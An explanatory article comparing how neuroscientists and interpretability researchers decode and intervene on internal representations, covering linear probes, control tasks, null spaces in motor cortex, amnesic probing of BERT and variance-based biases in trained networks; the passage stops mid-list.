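# Reading and manipulating internal representations in brains and artificial neural networks

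## What an internal representation is, and why researchers read and change it

An internal representation is a pattern of activity inside a brain or an artificial neural network that carries information about something, such as the tilt of a line or a rat's position in a maze. Neuroscientists have looked for such patterns in animals and people for about a century. More recently, other researchers have looked for them in artificial networks, the programs behind current image recognisers and chatbots, which learn their behaviour from data. This newer field is called mechanistic interpretability. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes its aim as understanding trained networks by identifying the internal mechanisms that produce their behaviour.

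Researchers in both fields read activity by recording it and working out what information it carries. They also change it by silencing units, stimulating them or overwriting their activity, and then observe how this affects behaviour. They need to do both because a recording cannot show whether the system uses the information in its activity. Some of the methods are nearly the same in the two fields. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the linear probe, a simple model that predicts a feature of the input from a network's activity, is essentially what brain-imaging researchers already knew as multi-voxel pattern analysis.

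### Activity as a vector

A unit is a single neuron, biological or artificial. An activity vector lists the activities of a network's units at one moment. If a network has three units with activities 2, 0 and 5, its activity vector is (2, 0, 5), which is a point in a three-dimensional space with one axis for each unit. A large language model has thousands of units at each stage of processing, so the space has thousands of axes, but the arithmetic is the same.

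A direction in this space gives each unit a fixed weight. Suppose the first of two units has a weight of 0.6 and the second a weight of 0.8. Activity of (5, 10) then has the value 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 10 = 11 along that direction. In general, for activity *r* and a direction *w* of length one, the value is *w·r* = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*r*ₙ. Directions matter because single units are often hard to interpret, and a combination of many units may follow one feature cleanly where no single unit does. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) lists neurons that encode several unrelated concepts, which are common in artificial networks, among the main obstacles to interpretation. Biological neurons can also respond to more than one feature, which neuroscientists call mixed selectivity.

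Several directions together span a subspace, as two directions on a tabletop span its whole surface. Some features need more than one direction. The angle of a clock hand, for example, returns to its starting point after a full turn, which a position moving in one direction along a straight line cannot do.

Artificial networks consist of layers of units. The input, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, enters at the first layer. Each unit in the next layer multiplies the activities it receives by weights learned in training, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. The multiplying and adding is the same operation as reading off a value along a direction, so a single unit in the next layer can compute a feature that lies along a direction in the current one. Researchers usually give this as the reason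 for assuming that the system could use any feature a weighted sum can recover. Brains also process information in stages, but their connections run backwards and sideways as well as forwards.

### Recording from brains and from models

Electrodes are the oldest way to record from individual neurons. Edgar Adrian amplified the signals from implanted electrodes with vacuum tubes and argued that nerves transmit information through their rate of signalling (Robins and De Brigard, 2024, *Introduction to the topical collection 'locating representations in the brain'*). In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel reported that some neurons in the cat's visual cortex responded to slits of light at particular orientations. In this kind of work, each entry in the activity vector is the number of electrical pulses (spikes) a neuron produces in a short window of time. Modern probes record hundreds of neurons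 at once with millisecond precision, but these are still a tiny sample of the neurons in the brain.

Calcium flows into a neuron when it fires. In calcium imaging, researchers give neurons a protein that glows more brightly in the presence of calcium, then film them through a microscope. One film can cover thousands of neurons, but the glow fades more slowly than spikes arrive, which blurs the timing of individual spikes.

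Much of the research on human brains depends on functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which requires no surgery. The scanner tracks changes in blood oxygen, which lag neural activity by several seconds. It produces a vector with one number per voxel, a small block of tissue that contains a very large number of neurons. Failing to find information in this vector is weak evidence that the brain lacks it. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) note in *Use and usability* that the information could be too localised or too short-lived for fMRI to detect.

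In an artificial network, the activity consists of numbers in a computer's memory, so the researcher only has to save them. Chris Olah, one of the founders of mechanistic interpretability, listed the resulting advantages in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021). A researcher can record every unit's response to millions of inputs, without noise, and can return later to the same units. The researcher can also read the strength of every connection, which even a complete map of a brain's wiring would not reveal, and can easily silence a unit or set it to a chosen value.

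The ability to repeat a network's computation exactly may matter most for experiments. A researcher who holds the input and any random choices fixed can change one number in the network and attribute any later difference to that change. This isn't possible with an animal, which is never in the same state twice. Different laboratories can also study the same network. Olah and colleagues elsewhere all knew unit 447 in one layer of InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, as a car detector. A neuroscientist who reports an interesting neuron cannot share it with other laboratories and soon loses access to it.

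The third difference is the learning history. The people who train a network can know every example it learned from, and they can train a second network with only one thing changed. An animal comes to the laboratory already shaped by evolution and by a lifetime of experience that nobody recorded.

These advantages require access to the network's weights and data. Companies with the most capable commercial models share neither with most outside researchers, who therefore often study smaller, openly available models. Even complete access has not settled what the recordings mean. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026), better tools for observing networks have widened the gap between finding a feature and knowing what the network computes with it, and have made that gap harder to notice. Neuroscience has repeatedly faced the same problem.

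### Principal component analysis

Researchers usually begin by reducing the activity of thousands of units to a few dimensions, because nobody can look at it all directly. A standard method is principal component analysis (PCA). With only two units, for example, each moment of the recording can be plotted as a dot on a graph, with the first unit's activity on the horizontal axis and the second's on the vertical axis. If the two units' activity tends to rise and fall together, the dots form a long, thin cloud that slopes upwards. The first principal component is the long axis of that cloud, and the second crosses it at a right angle.

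Suppose the variance of the dots, a measure of their spread, is 9 along the long axis and 1 across it. The first component then accounts for 9/(9 + 1), or 90%, of the total variance. A researcher who keeps only each dot's position along the long axis describes each moment with one number instead of two and loses 10% of the variance. With more units, the first component is still the direction *w* for which *w·r* varies most, and each later component is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to all the earlier ones.

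This calculation doesn't depend on what the system does with its activity. If the two units belonged to an animal that turned left whenever the dot lay above the long axis and right whenever it lay below, the animal's choice would depend entirely on the 10% that the researcher discarded. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem in artificial networks. The leading components show a simple feature clearly but barely show a complex one, even though the network computes both equally reliably.

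### What counts as a representation

The loosest definition makes activity a representation of anything it correlates with. Baker, Lange and colleagues observe that this usage is common in machine learning, where the activity of any intermediate layer counts as a representation of the input. It lets researchers study the mathematical properties of activity without first settling a philosophical argument. But the definition is very broad, since by the same standard a person's heart rate represents their excitement. It also gives no way for a representation to be wrong. Someone who puts on glasses that flip the image will reach left for an object on the right, and it is natural to say that their visual system misrepresents where the object is, yet the activity carries as much information about the object's position as before.

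A stricter definition requires the information to be in a usable format. The signals that leave the retina contain information about which object a person is looking at, but only a complicated decoder could extract it. Several stages later, in the inferotemporal cortex, a weighted sum of neural activity is enough to recover some of the object's properties. Even so, decoding a feature shows only that the rest of the brain could decode it too, not that it does.

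Stricter definitions require that the system use the information. In *Three aspects of representation in neuroscience*, Baker, Lansdell and Kording (2022) distinguish correlation with the represented content, a causal role (a characteristic effect on behaviour) and teleology (a purpose that the behaviour serves). Penn Today's *Defining neural representation* gives the example of a mouse with neurons that fire whenever it sees a predator. Their firing makes the mouse run or hide, and the purpose of that behaviour is survival.

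Purpose helps determine what neural activity represents and when it is mistaken. An earlier draft by the same three researchers, *A Philosophical Understanding of Representation for Neuroscience* (2021), discusses animals that flee from a dark, looming shape. The neurons involved correlate with an expanding dark patch of light, but such patches are harmless, and danger explains why the animal flees. Correlation alone cannot determine whether the neurons represent the patch or the danger, and without a purpose there is no basis for calling it a mistake when the animal runs from a shadow.

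The philosopher Rosa Cao draws a similar standard from laboratory practice. *What are representations for?* (Cao, 2022) distinguishes patterns of activity that researchers identify by their covariation with some variable from things that play a functional role, such as carrying information for a user. In a paper that Robins and De Brigard summarise, Cao calls for evidence that researchers can identify the pattern and find it again, and that manipulating it changes the system in functionally relevant ways. Many things can qualify, and whether a given one does depends partly on the research project. Cao also warns that the second requirement is easy to overlook when machine-learning decoders can extract so much from neural data.

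The most detailed scheme comes from Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*. Their example is a person who looks at apples and decides whether to eat them. Let *s* be the ripeness of the apple, *r* the neural response and *n* some other feature, such as colour. *H* stands for entropy, the amount of uncertainty about a variable, and *I* for mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another; a vertical bar means "given". Three of their four dimensions describe how the response relates to features of the world:

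- Sensitivity, *I(s;r)/H(s)*, is the share of the uncertainty about ripeness that the response removes.
- Specificity, *I(s;r)/H(r)*, is the share of the response's own variability that ripeness explains.
- Invariance, 1 − *I(n;r|s)/H(r|s)*, is high when colour makes no further difference to the response once ripeness is given.

Sensitivity, specificity and invariance can differ widely for the same response. Suppose apples are ripe or unripe and red or green, with all four combinations equally likely, and the response takes a different level for each combination. Ripeness then has an entropy of 1 bit, the response has an entropy of 2 bits, and the two share 1 bit. Sensitivity is 1, so an observer could read ripeness off the response perfectly. Specificity is only one half, because the other half of the response's variability comes from colour, and invariance to colour is 0. Reporting only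 that ripeness can be decoded would leave out the specificity and invariance results. The results also depend on which features the experimenter includes. If every red apple in the experiment were ripe and every green one unripe, a response to colour alone would look like a response to ripeness.

Their fourth dimension, functionality, is whether the system uses the response, which correlation alone cannot establish. For example, activity might spill over from the area that guides a decision into a neighbouring area. The neighbouring area's activity would then carry information about both the apple's ripeness and the person's choice without contributing to the choice. The best evidence comes from changing the response while keeping the stimulus and the task the same. Pohl and colleagues cite a classic experiment in which Daniel Salzman and others stimulated neurons that respond most strongly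 to a particular direction of motion, which biased reports of perceived motion towards that direction.

Lampinen and colleagues condense this literature into a working definition for both brains and networks. A pattern of activity is a representation to the extent that researchers can consistently decode the expected content from it and that intervening on it changes behaviour in the expected way. This definition leaves out purpose, so it lacks the account of error that Baker, Lansdell and Kording wanted, but experiments can test both of its conditions.

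Some researchers would drop the notion of representation altogether. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen (2019), who defend it, describe the rival proposal as understanding the brain more simply as a dynamical system, through the rules by which its state changes over time. Walter Freeman and Christine Skarda took a similar position in 1990, and the philosopher Luis Favela has argued more recently that research on motor control and in other areas increasingly manages without representations. Cao quotes the neuroscientist Florian Engert making a similar point: "You get spikes in … you get spikes out."

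Scientists are less certain about what counts as a representation than their vocabulary suggests. In *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, Favela and Machery (2023) gave 736 psychologists, neuroscientists and philosophers short accounts of brain recordings. They asked how far respondents agreed with six descriptions of the activity, including that it "represents" the stimulus and that it "responds" to it. Respondents were unsure which kinds of activity involved representations, and they preferred the plainer causal descriptions. Answers differed little between disciplines. This uncertainty affects claims about what activity means more than it affects the experiments, because a sceptic can accept that a decoder predicts a feature, or that stimulation changes a choice, and describe both in causal terms.

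### Lampinen's talk at UniReps

On 15 December 2023, researchers from machine learning, neuroscience and cognitive science met at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, for the first workshop on Unifying Representations in Neural Models (UniReps). It covered why, when and how different learning processes produce similar representations. About 800 people attended in person and another 50 online (Fumero, Dominé and colleagues, 2023, *Preface of UniReps*).

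Andrew Lampinen, a research scientist at Google DeepMind with a doctorate in cognitive psychology, was one of the invited speakers. The abstract of the talk, *A rose by any other representation*, starts from the premise that representations are of interest mainly for what they contribute to a system's computations, whether the goal is to understand the system or to improve it. Lampinen warned that representations can give a misleading picture of those computations. Features that matter equally to what a system does may account for very unequal shares of the variance in its activity, so variance is a poor guide to importance. A simplified network, such as one reduced to its leading principal components, may behave like the original on familiar inputs but differently on new ones. Two systems can have similar representations without computing similar things. The representations of people and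 animals also shift with context and over time, so averaging them to compare with a static model discards part of what is interesting and makes the brain look noisier than it is.

Lampinen did not think these difficulties made the research hopeless. Neuroscientists had discussed them for many years, and the talk was meant to build intuitions for them. The abstract even presents them as somewhat encouraging, because if a system's representations can so easily fail to reflect its computations, the similarities that researchers do find between different systems are all the more surprising.

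## Decoding a feature from activity, and whether the system uses it

Researchers often find a candidate representation by training a decoder, or probe, on recorded activity. Suppose a neuroscientist records 100 neurons while a monkey watches dots drift left or right. The neuroscientist trains a decoder on some of the trials, labeled with the dots' direction, then tests whether it can predict the direction on the rest from the activity alone.

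### Training and testing a decoder

A linear decoder computes *w·r + b*, a weighted sum of the units' activities plus a constant. A positive result means "right" and a negative one means "left". Training adjusts *w* and *b* to make these predictions match the correct answers as closely as possible. With two units, this is equivalent to drawing a straight line across the graph of their activities to separate the "left" trials from the "right" trials.

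A good fit to the training trials is weak evidence that the activity carries information about the feature. With 100 neurons and only 50 trials, a linear decoder can almost always separate two groups of trials perfectly, even with shuffled labels. Researchers therefore hold some trials out of training and report accuracy on those. A decoder trained on shuffled labels performs roughly at chance on the held-out trials, because it has learned nothing that applies to them.

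Held-out testing is weaker when the same items recur in the training and test data, as words do in text. A probe that recognises the word "dog" can label it a noun from memory, even if the activity contains nothing about grammar. To measure how well a probe can memorise labels, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary one of 45 part-of-speech labels at random and kept that label the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can do well on this control task only by identifying each word and memorising its label. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

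A linear probe trained on activity from ELMo, a language model, labelled parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and scored 71.2% on the control task. The difference, its selectivity, was 26.0. A probe that was itself a small neural network scored about the same on the real task (97.3%) but 92.8% on the control task. Its selectivity was only 4.5, so it could have achieved most of its accuracy by memorising. Reducing its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and barely reduced accuracy. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4), perhaps because words are easier to identify from the first layer.

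The verdict on a probe depends on how researchers build the control task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is unlike natural language and favours pure memorising, because "love" always gets the same control label even though it can be a noun or a verb in real sentences. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.5% on a control task, only 19.8 points below its score on the real one. Selectivity, the gap between the two scores, would have ranked it as the worst probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests pointed the opposite way. Activity that identifies each word helps a probe with the control task, since the label depends on the word. The paper therefore questions the assumption that random labels leave nothing in the activity for a probe to use.

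### Decodable activity that leaves the output unchanged

A decoder can pass all of these checks and still read something that has no effect on the system's output. Take two units with activities *x*₁ and *x*₂, and a next stage that computes *x*₁ + *x*₂. When an apple is red the activity is (3, −3), and when it is green the activity is (−3, 3). A decoder that computes *x*₁ − *x*₂ gets 6 for red and −6 for green, so it is always right. But the next stage gets 3 − 3 = 0 for red and −3 + 3 = 0 for green, so colour has no effect on its output.

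Colour moves the activity only along the direction (1, −1), which leaves the sum unchanged. Directions that don't change the output make up its null space. Moving the activity from (3, −3) to (4, −2), by contrast, changes the output from 0 to 2 but leaves the decoder's result at 6. Null spaces can be very large. If 1,000 units influence the next stage only through 10 weighted sums, activity can vary in at least 990 dimensions without changing any of those sums.

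Something similar seems to happen in motor cortex. Its neurons become active while a monkey waits to reach for a target, and their activity varies with the direction of the upcoming reach. The muscles stay still, even though motor cortex projects to the spinal cord. The standard explanation was that preparatory activity is a version of movement activity too weak to move the arm.

Kaufman, Churchland and colleagues (2014), in *Cortical activity in the null space*, proposed that the activity cancels out instead. Monkeys saw a target, waited for a signal and then reached along a straight or curved path. The researchers fitted a linear map from neural activity to muscle activity during the movement, then applied it to the waiting period. The map predicted almost no muscle activity, because changes in different neurons offset one another, as 3 and −3 do in the example. The researchers also found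 evidence of the same cancellation between dorsal premotor cortex and primary motor cortex, which largely explained why preparatory activity was weaker in primary motor cortex.

Activity that is null for the muscles may still have a purpose elsewhere. *Conservation of preparatory neural events in monkey motor cortex* (2018) compared reaches that monkeys made on a signal, reaches they started themselves and fast, almost automatic reaches. The preparatory pattern appeared in all three, although it led the movement pattern by only a few tens of milliseconds in the fast reaches. This fits the idea that the preparatory pattern sets the starting state for the activity that drives the movement, and is hard to explain if the pattern only holds a movement back. In the two-unit example, a second area that computed *x*₁ − *x*₂ would depend entirely on colour. A researcher who claims that a system doesn't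 use some information therefore has to specify which target doesn't use it, and when.

Lebedev (2017) criticises the motor-cortex result in *Cortical activity in the null space*, a commentary with the same main title as Kaufman's paper. He points out that the fitted weights reflect correlations and may not match real connections, since a common input could drive both the neurons and the muscles. Kaufman's monkeys also had to look at the centre of the display while they waited but could move their eyes during the reach. Gaze affects activity in these areas, so it might explain part of the change between the two periods. In earlier experiments without this restriction on gaze, Apostolos Georgopoulos and colleagues found that a similar linear readout pointed towards the coming movement during the delay.

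Cancellation in a null space may not be the only way to prepare a movement without making it. Darlington and Lisberger (2020), in *Mechanisms that allow cortical preparatory activity without inappropriate movement*, recorded from a region that helps monkeys follow moving objects with their eyes. Preparatory firing there predicted the movement that followed, which is evidence against cancellation in that region. They suggest that the region's output controls how strongly the eyes respond to visual motion, so its activity can rise without moving the eyes.

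### Features that a network does not need

Researchers can control what an artificial network learns, so they can test whether it encodes features that are useless for its task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to read two sentences and decide whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. In one training set of 69,652 pairs, every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help distinguish the answers. For comparison, they trained the same networks on an equal number of pairs with mixed tenses.

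They then trained probes to tell past from present tense, where guessing would give 50%. In one type of network, the probe was 82.8% accurate after past-tense training and 82.9% after mixed training. Probes for whether the subject or object was singular or plural gave similar results.

Much of this information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which were pretrained on other text. When the same type of network started from random vectors instead and was trained on the full dataset, accuracy for tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. But even with random vectors, networks trained on only the past tense encoded tense about as well as those trained on a mixture.

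A synthetic task removed any link to language. The network had to decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, *a* or *b*, and the researchers inserted a *c* at random into half of the strings. The *c* had no bearing on the answer, yet a probe could detect it well above chance. The probe was less accurate on networks with fewer units, which suggests that spare capacity helps irrelevant information persist.

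### Removing decodable information

Ravichander's team knew that the task didn't require tense because they had built the training set. For an existing model, researchers can instead remove the information and see whether performance suffers. For a decoder direction *w* of length one, they replace the activity *r* with *r* − (*w·r*)*w*, which sets the component along *w* to zero. In the two-unit example, this turns both (3, −3) and (−3, 3) into (0, 0). The decoder can no longer distinguish red from green, but the output stays at 0, so the test correctly shows that this output does not use colour.

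In a large network, a new decoder can often find the same feature along another direction. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) therefore repeated the procedure until no linear decoder did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. They removed six grammatical properties, one at a time, from the last layer of the language model BERT and measured how often it still predicted the right word. The input included the word to be predicted, so accuracy was about 94% before they removed anything. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

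| Property | Guessing the most common label (%) | Probe accuracy (%) | Word prediction after removing the property (%) | Word prediction after removing random directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 11.4 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Fine part of speech | 13.2 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Coarse part of speech | 31.8 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 86.1 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
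| Start of phrase | 59.3 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of phrase | 58.5 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes could read the starts and ends of phrases fairly well, yet removing this information did not make word prediction any worse. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of removal, though six is a small sample. Removing the coarse parts of speech made BERT replace "and", "of" and "a" with words such as "rotate", "say" and "final".

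The largest drop in the table, for grammatical relations, is the hardest to interpret because the researchers removed 738 directions from a 768-dimensional space, and removing 738 random directions did almost as much damage. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the test for the first three properties. With the original method, removing random directions did more damage than removing the targeted ones for two of the three.

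They then tried two more precise methods. Mean projection removes one direction for each label, the difference between the average activity for that label and the average for all the others. Removing grammatical relations this way took only 41 directions and lowered word prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 79.5%, while removing 41 random directions left it at 94.0%. LEACE, which provably removes all linear information about a feature, lowered accuracy to 86.8%. BERT seems to use grammatical relations, but most of the 87-point drop in the original experiment probably came from damage to other information.

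They did not retest phrase boundaries, but removing too much information is unlikely to explain that result, because it would have made performance worse. However, the model may have used the boundaries in earlier layers. When Elazar and colleagues hid the words to be predicted and removed phrase boundary information from earlier layers, removing it from the middle of the network had the largest effect.

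Removal can also be incomplete. After Elazar and colleagues removed coarse parts of speech from one of the first seven layers, again with the words visible, probes on later layers were only about 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual. The procedure had removed only what a linear decoder could find, and the later layers recovered much of the rest. When features correlate, removal can instead take out too much. For example, a word's position is related to its grammatical role, so removing one may remove part of the other. To check for this, the researchers gave the model back the correct labels and retrained its final stage. Performance returned for most properties but not fully for grammatical relations.

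### Relating decoded information to human behaviour

Researchers cannot erase a chosen direction from the activity of a person's visual cortex, but they can test whether decoded information predicts what the person does. In distance-to-bound analysis, they measure how far each activity pattern lies from the decoder's boundary. Patterns farther from the boundary should correspond to easier judgements and faster responses.

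*Neural Decoding and "Inner" Psychophysics* (2016) describes an experiment of this kind by Thomas Carlson and colleagues. People judged as quickly as they could whether pictured objects were animate. The researchers trained a decoder to make the same distinction from fMRI responses in inferior temporal cortex to 92 images, and the distance of each image's response from the decoder's boundary predicted reaction time. *Emerging Object Representations in the Visual System Predict Reaction Times for Categorization* (2015) used magnetoencephalography, which tracks brain activity millisecond by millisecond. Distance began to predict reaction time at about the moment when decoding was most accurate.

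*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* describes a 2018 study in which Tijl Grootswagers and colleagues decoded the category of an object across broad parts of the human visual system, but found that only some of those representations predicted how people categorised objects. Decoding alone would not have shown which ones did. *Identifying and characterizing scene representations relevant for categorization behavior* (2025) used distance-to-bound analysis to make the same distinction for photographs of scenes.

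Even when a decoded feature predicts behaviour, the evidence that the system uses it is correlational. A clear photograph, for example, may produce a fast response and also a distinctive pattern in many regions, including some that contribute nothing to the decision. Prediction of behaviour is therefore better evidence of use than decoding alone, but weaker than a successful removal experiment.

### What decoding is still good for

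Some researchers consider it potentially invalid, as a matter of logic, to infer what information the brain represents from what can be decoded. Lampinen and colleagues cite Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2019) among them. Successful decoding shows that activity differs with a feature and that a decoder can exploit the difference, but not that the rest of the brain does. The experimenter chooses the labels, trains the decoder on many correct answers and gives it every recorded voxel at once, whereas a downstream neuron receives only some of those signals and its function may never have required the distinction. Using a linear decoder makes it plausible that neurons could read the information, but the red and green apples were also linearly decodable.

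Researchers usually respond by treating decoding as the first of two conditions and an intervention as the second, as Lampinen and colleagues do. Decoding then narrows the candidates for intervention, and in the BERT experiments it also supplied the directions to remove. Elazar and colleagues note that a probe performing at chance leaves nothing further to test, and Ravichander and colleagues suggest that a negative result can be more informative than a positive one. But a negative result is informative only if the decoder and recording are good enough. A linear decoder can miss information in a more complicated format, and a feature the system uses may account for very little of its activity.

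The problem persists in research on large language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, still presents control tasks as a way to check whether a probe reflects the model or the probe's own capacity to learn. But a highly selective probe can still read something the model ignores. Better removal methods have also been slow to spread. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues counted 125 citations of the older procedure since 2024 in papers that mentioned neither mean projection nor LEACE.

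Recent work does adapt its controls to the model. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) reports that probes on two language models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, predicted which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning would succeed when patched into another run. Earlier states succeeded more often, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting a state's position. The control probes were therefore trained on labels shuffled among states at the same position.

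The researchers scored each probe by the probability that it ranked a successful state above an unsuccessful one, where chance is 0.5. The real probes scored higher than their controls in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 for LLaMA and 0.263 for Qwen, so they detected more than position. Because the labels came from an intervention, these probes are more closely tied to the model's behaviour than a probe for tense or part of speech. They could still be detecting something that accompanies success without causing it. Moving an unsuccessful state along the probe's direction and checking whether it then succeeds would help to test this.

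## How strongly a feature is represented, and how much it matters

Researchers usually start by studying the patterns in a recording that vary most. PCA builds in this choice, and so does regression when researchers use it to predict activity from features of the input and rank the features by how much variation they predict. Both methods summarise a recording well, but they can mislead researchers who assume that a larger signal is more important. Lampinen listed this difficulty first in a talk at NeurIPS, and attributed the mismatch between size and importance to learning dynamics and other extrinsic factors.

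### Variance explained

A decoder predicts a feature from activity. To measure variance explained, researchers work in the opposite direction and predict the activity of every unit from the feature. Let *rᵢ* be the activity vector for input *i*, *r̄* the average activity vector, and *r̂ᵢ* the best prediction of *rᵢ* from the feature's value. The variance explained is then

*R*² = 1 − Σ|*rᵢ* − *r̂ᵢ*|² / Σ|*rᵢ* − *r̄*|²

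The bottom of the fraction is the total variation in activity, and the top is the variation that remains once the feature is known.

Suppose feature A sets the activity of one unit to 3 or −3, and feature B sets that of a second unit to 1 or −1. If the features are independent and each feature's two values are equally common, the activity vectors (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1) are equally common too. Their average is (0, 0), and each is a squared distance of 3² + 1² = 10 from it. Someone who knows only A predicts (3, 0) or (−3, 0), with a squared error of 1, so A explains 1 − 1/10 = 90% of the variance. Someone who knows only B has a squared error of 9, so B explains 10%.

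A decoder would not reveal this difference, because the sign of each unit's activity gives the value of its feature without error. But a researcher who keeps only the first principal component retains the first unit's activity and loses B completely. The system can still use B, because a later stage can give it a larger weight.

The result depends on the scale of the signal. Pohl and colleagues use an information measure, specificity, for the share of a response's variability that a feature explains. Specificity would be one half for both A and B, since each accounts for one of the two bits in the response.

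Noise gives researchers some reason to care about scale. If each unit's activity varied randomly with a standard deviation of 1, the sign of that activity would still identify A correctly 99.9% of the time, but B only 84% of the time. A brain might therefore need a strong signal, or many neurons, to represent a feature that matters. The argument is weaker for artificial networks, which usually run without noise.

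### Two features that matter equally

In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) tested whether trained networks develop imbalances like the one between A and B. They gave networks lists of 32 zeros and ones (an appendix gives the number as 64) and trained them to report two features through separate outputs. The easy feature was the value of one input. The hard feature was whether an odd number of four other inputs were ones (their sum modulo 2). The remaining inputs were random and irrelevant.

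The hard feature is hard because flipping any one of its four inputs always flips the answer, so no weighted sum of the inputs can compute it. In the main runs, the researchers copied the easy feature onto four inputs to match the hard feature. With a single copy, the gap between the two features was only slightly smaller.

After training, the networks output both features perfectly on new inputs. Each output depended on a weighted sum of the 64 units in the last hidden layer, so the networks used both features in the same way from that layer onwards. Yet Lampinen and colleagues report in *Representation biases* that the easy feature explained over 50% of the layer's variance and the hard feature only about 5%.

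The imbalance grew during training. Even before training, a linear decoder could read the easy feature from the last hidden layer with at least 98% accuracy, and the networks learned to output it almost immediately. But the variance it explained kept growing long afterwards, especially while performance on the hard feature was improving fastest. Most units responded to the easy feature, and even in units that carried information about the hard feature, the easy one usually explained more of the activity. A researcher who labelled each unit by its strongest response would therefore rarely notice the hard feature.

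On a PCA plot of the first two components, the activity formed two clusters that matched the two values of the easy feature, with no visible trace of the hard one. When the researchers kept only those two components, the network still output the easy feature perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard feature fell to chance and stayed there until they kept at least four. In other networks, each easy feature they added to the task moved the hard feature one component later, from the third to as far as the sixth. In a network that computes hundreds of features, important ones could therefore lie far beyond the components that researchers normally plot.

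To check that the activity they had identified affected behaviour, Lampinen and colleagues added or subtracted multiples of the average difference in activity between inputs with and without a feature. A large enough multiple flipped the network's answer about that feature for every test input, and left its answers about the other feature unchanged unless the multiple was extremely large. The hard feature needed a smaller change because it was represented more weakly. In the two-unit example, moving A from 3 to −3 takes a shift of 6, while moving B from 1 to −1 takes only 2. A weakly represented feature can therefore fully control an output, though a disturbance may also upset it more easily.

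### Why the easy feature explains more

Networks usually learn simple features before complex ones, so the easy feature might explain more variance only because it was learned first. To test this, the researchers trained some networks on the hard feature alone until they had mastered it, and only then added the easy feature. The hard feature explained more variance at first, but the easy one soon overtook it and ended ahead, though by less than usual. Training on the easy feature first made little difference, since networks learn it first anyway.

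The other cause is that a network can represent a nonlinear feature in several ways. For example, exclusive or (XOR) is 1 when exactly one of two inputs, X and Y, is on. A network could compute XOR with one unit for "at least one input is on" and another for "both are on", subtracting the second from the first. It could also use one unit for "only X is on" and another for "only Y is on", and add them.

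| X | Y | XOR | Activity of "either" and "both" | Activity of "only X" and "only Y" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |

In both versions the units serve only to compute XOR, and a weighted sum recovers it perfectly, but XOR explains only a third of their variance. When XOR is 1, for instance, the best prediction for the "only X" and "only Y" units is (0.5, 0.5), which never occurs. The squared error averages 0.25 across all inputs, against a total variance of 0.375, so *R*² = 1 − 0.25/0.375 = 1/3. The two versions also discard different information. The "either" and "both" units respond the same way to X alone as to Y alone, while the "only X" and "only Y" units respond the same way when both inputs are present as when neither is, so no calculation can convert one version into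 the other. The simple ways of representing a linear feature, by contrast, are all linear transformations of one another.

To allow for these alternatives, Lampinen and colleagues gave the regression a separate label for every pattern of the inputs relevant to the hard feature, such as the 16 patterns for the sum of four inputs. The regression could then account for activity related to any function of those inputs, including intermediate steps. A large gap remained when networks had learned both features together, but it vanished when they had learned the hard feature first, and for some hard features it slightly reversed. Learning order and the variety of possible representations seem to explain the imbalance in these networks.

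That variety may shrink when a task leaves a network with no spare capacity. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, two minimal networks that solve a sufficiently hard task must have closely matching representations, down to single units. The theorems don't contradict the experiment, because its networks had many more units than the task required.

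### Other tasks and architectures

Properties other than complexity also affected how much variance a feature explained. Lampinen and colleagues also trained networks on two easy and two hard features, with one of each kind present in 50% of the examples and the other in 10%. The rare features explained less variance than common ones of equal difficulty, although the networks reported all four perfectly. In transformers, the type of network behind current language models, features that the model reported earlier in its output generally explained more variance. Features with many possible answers, such as which noun is the subject of a sentence, also explained more than features with two, such as whether that noun is singular.

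The bias towards simple features appeared in most of the networks they tested, and deeper networks had larger gaps. There were exceptions:

- Some transformers read strings of nested brackets. Just before the output, the simplest feature (the type of the first bracket) explained the most variance, but at the end of the encoder, the part that processes the input, the maximum depth of nesting did.
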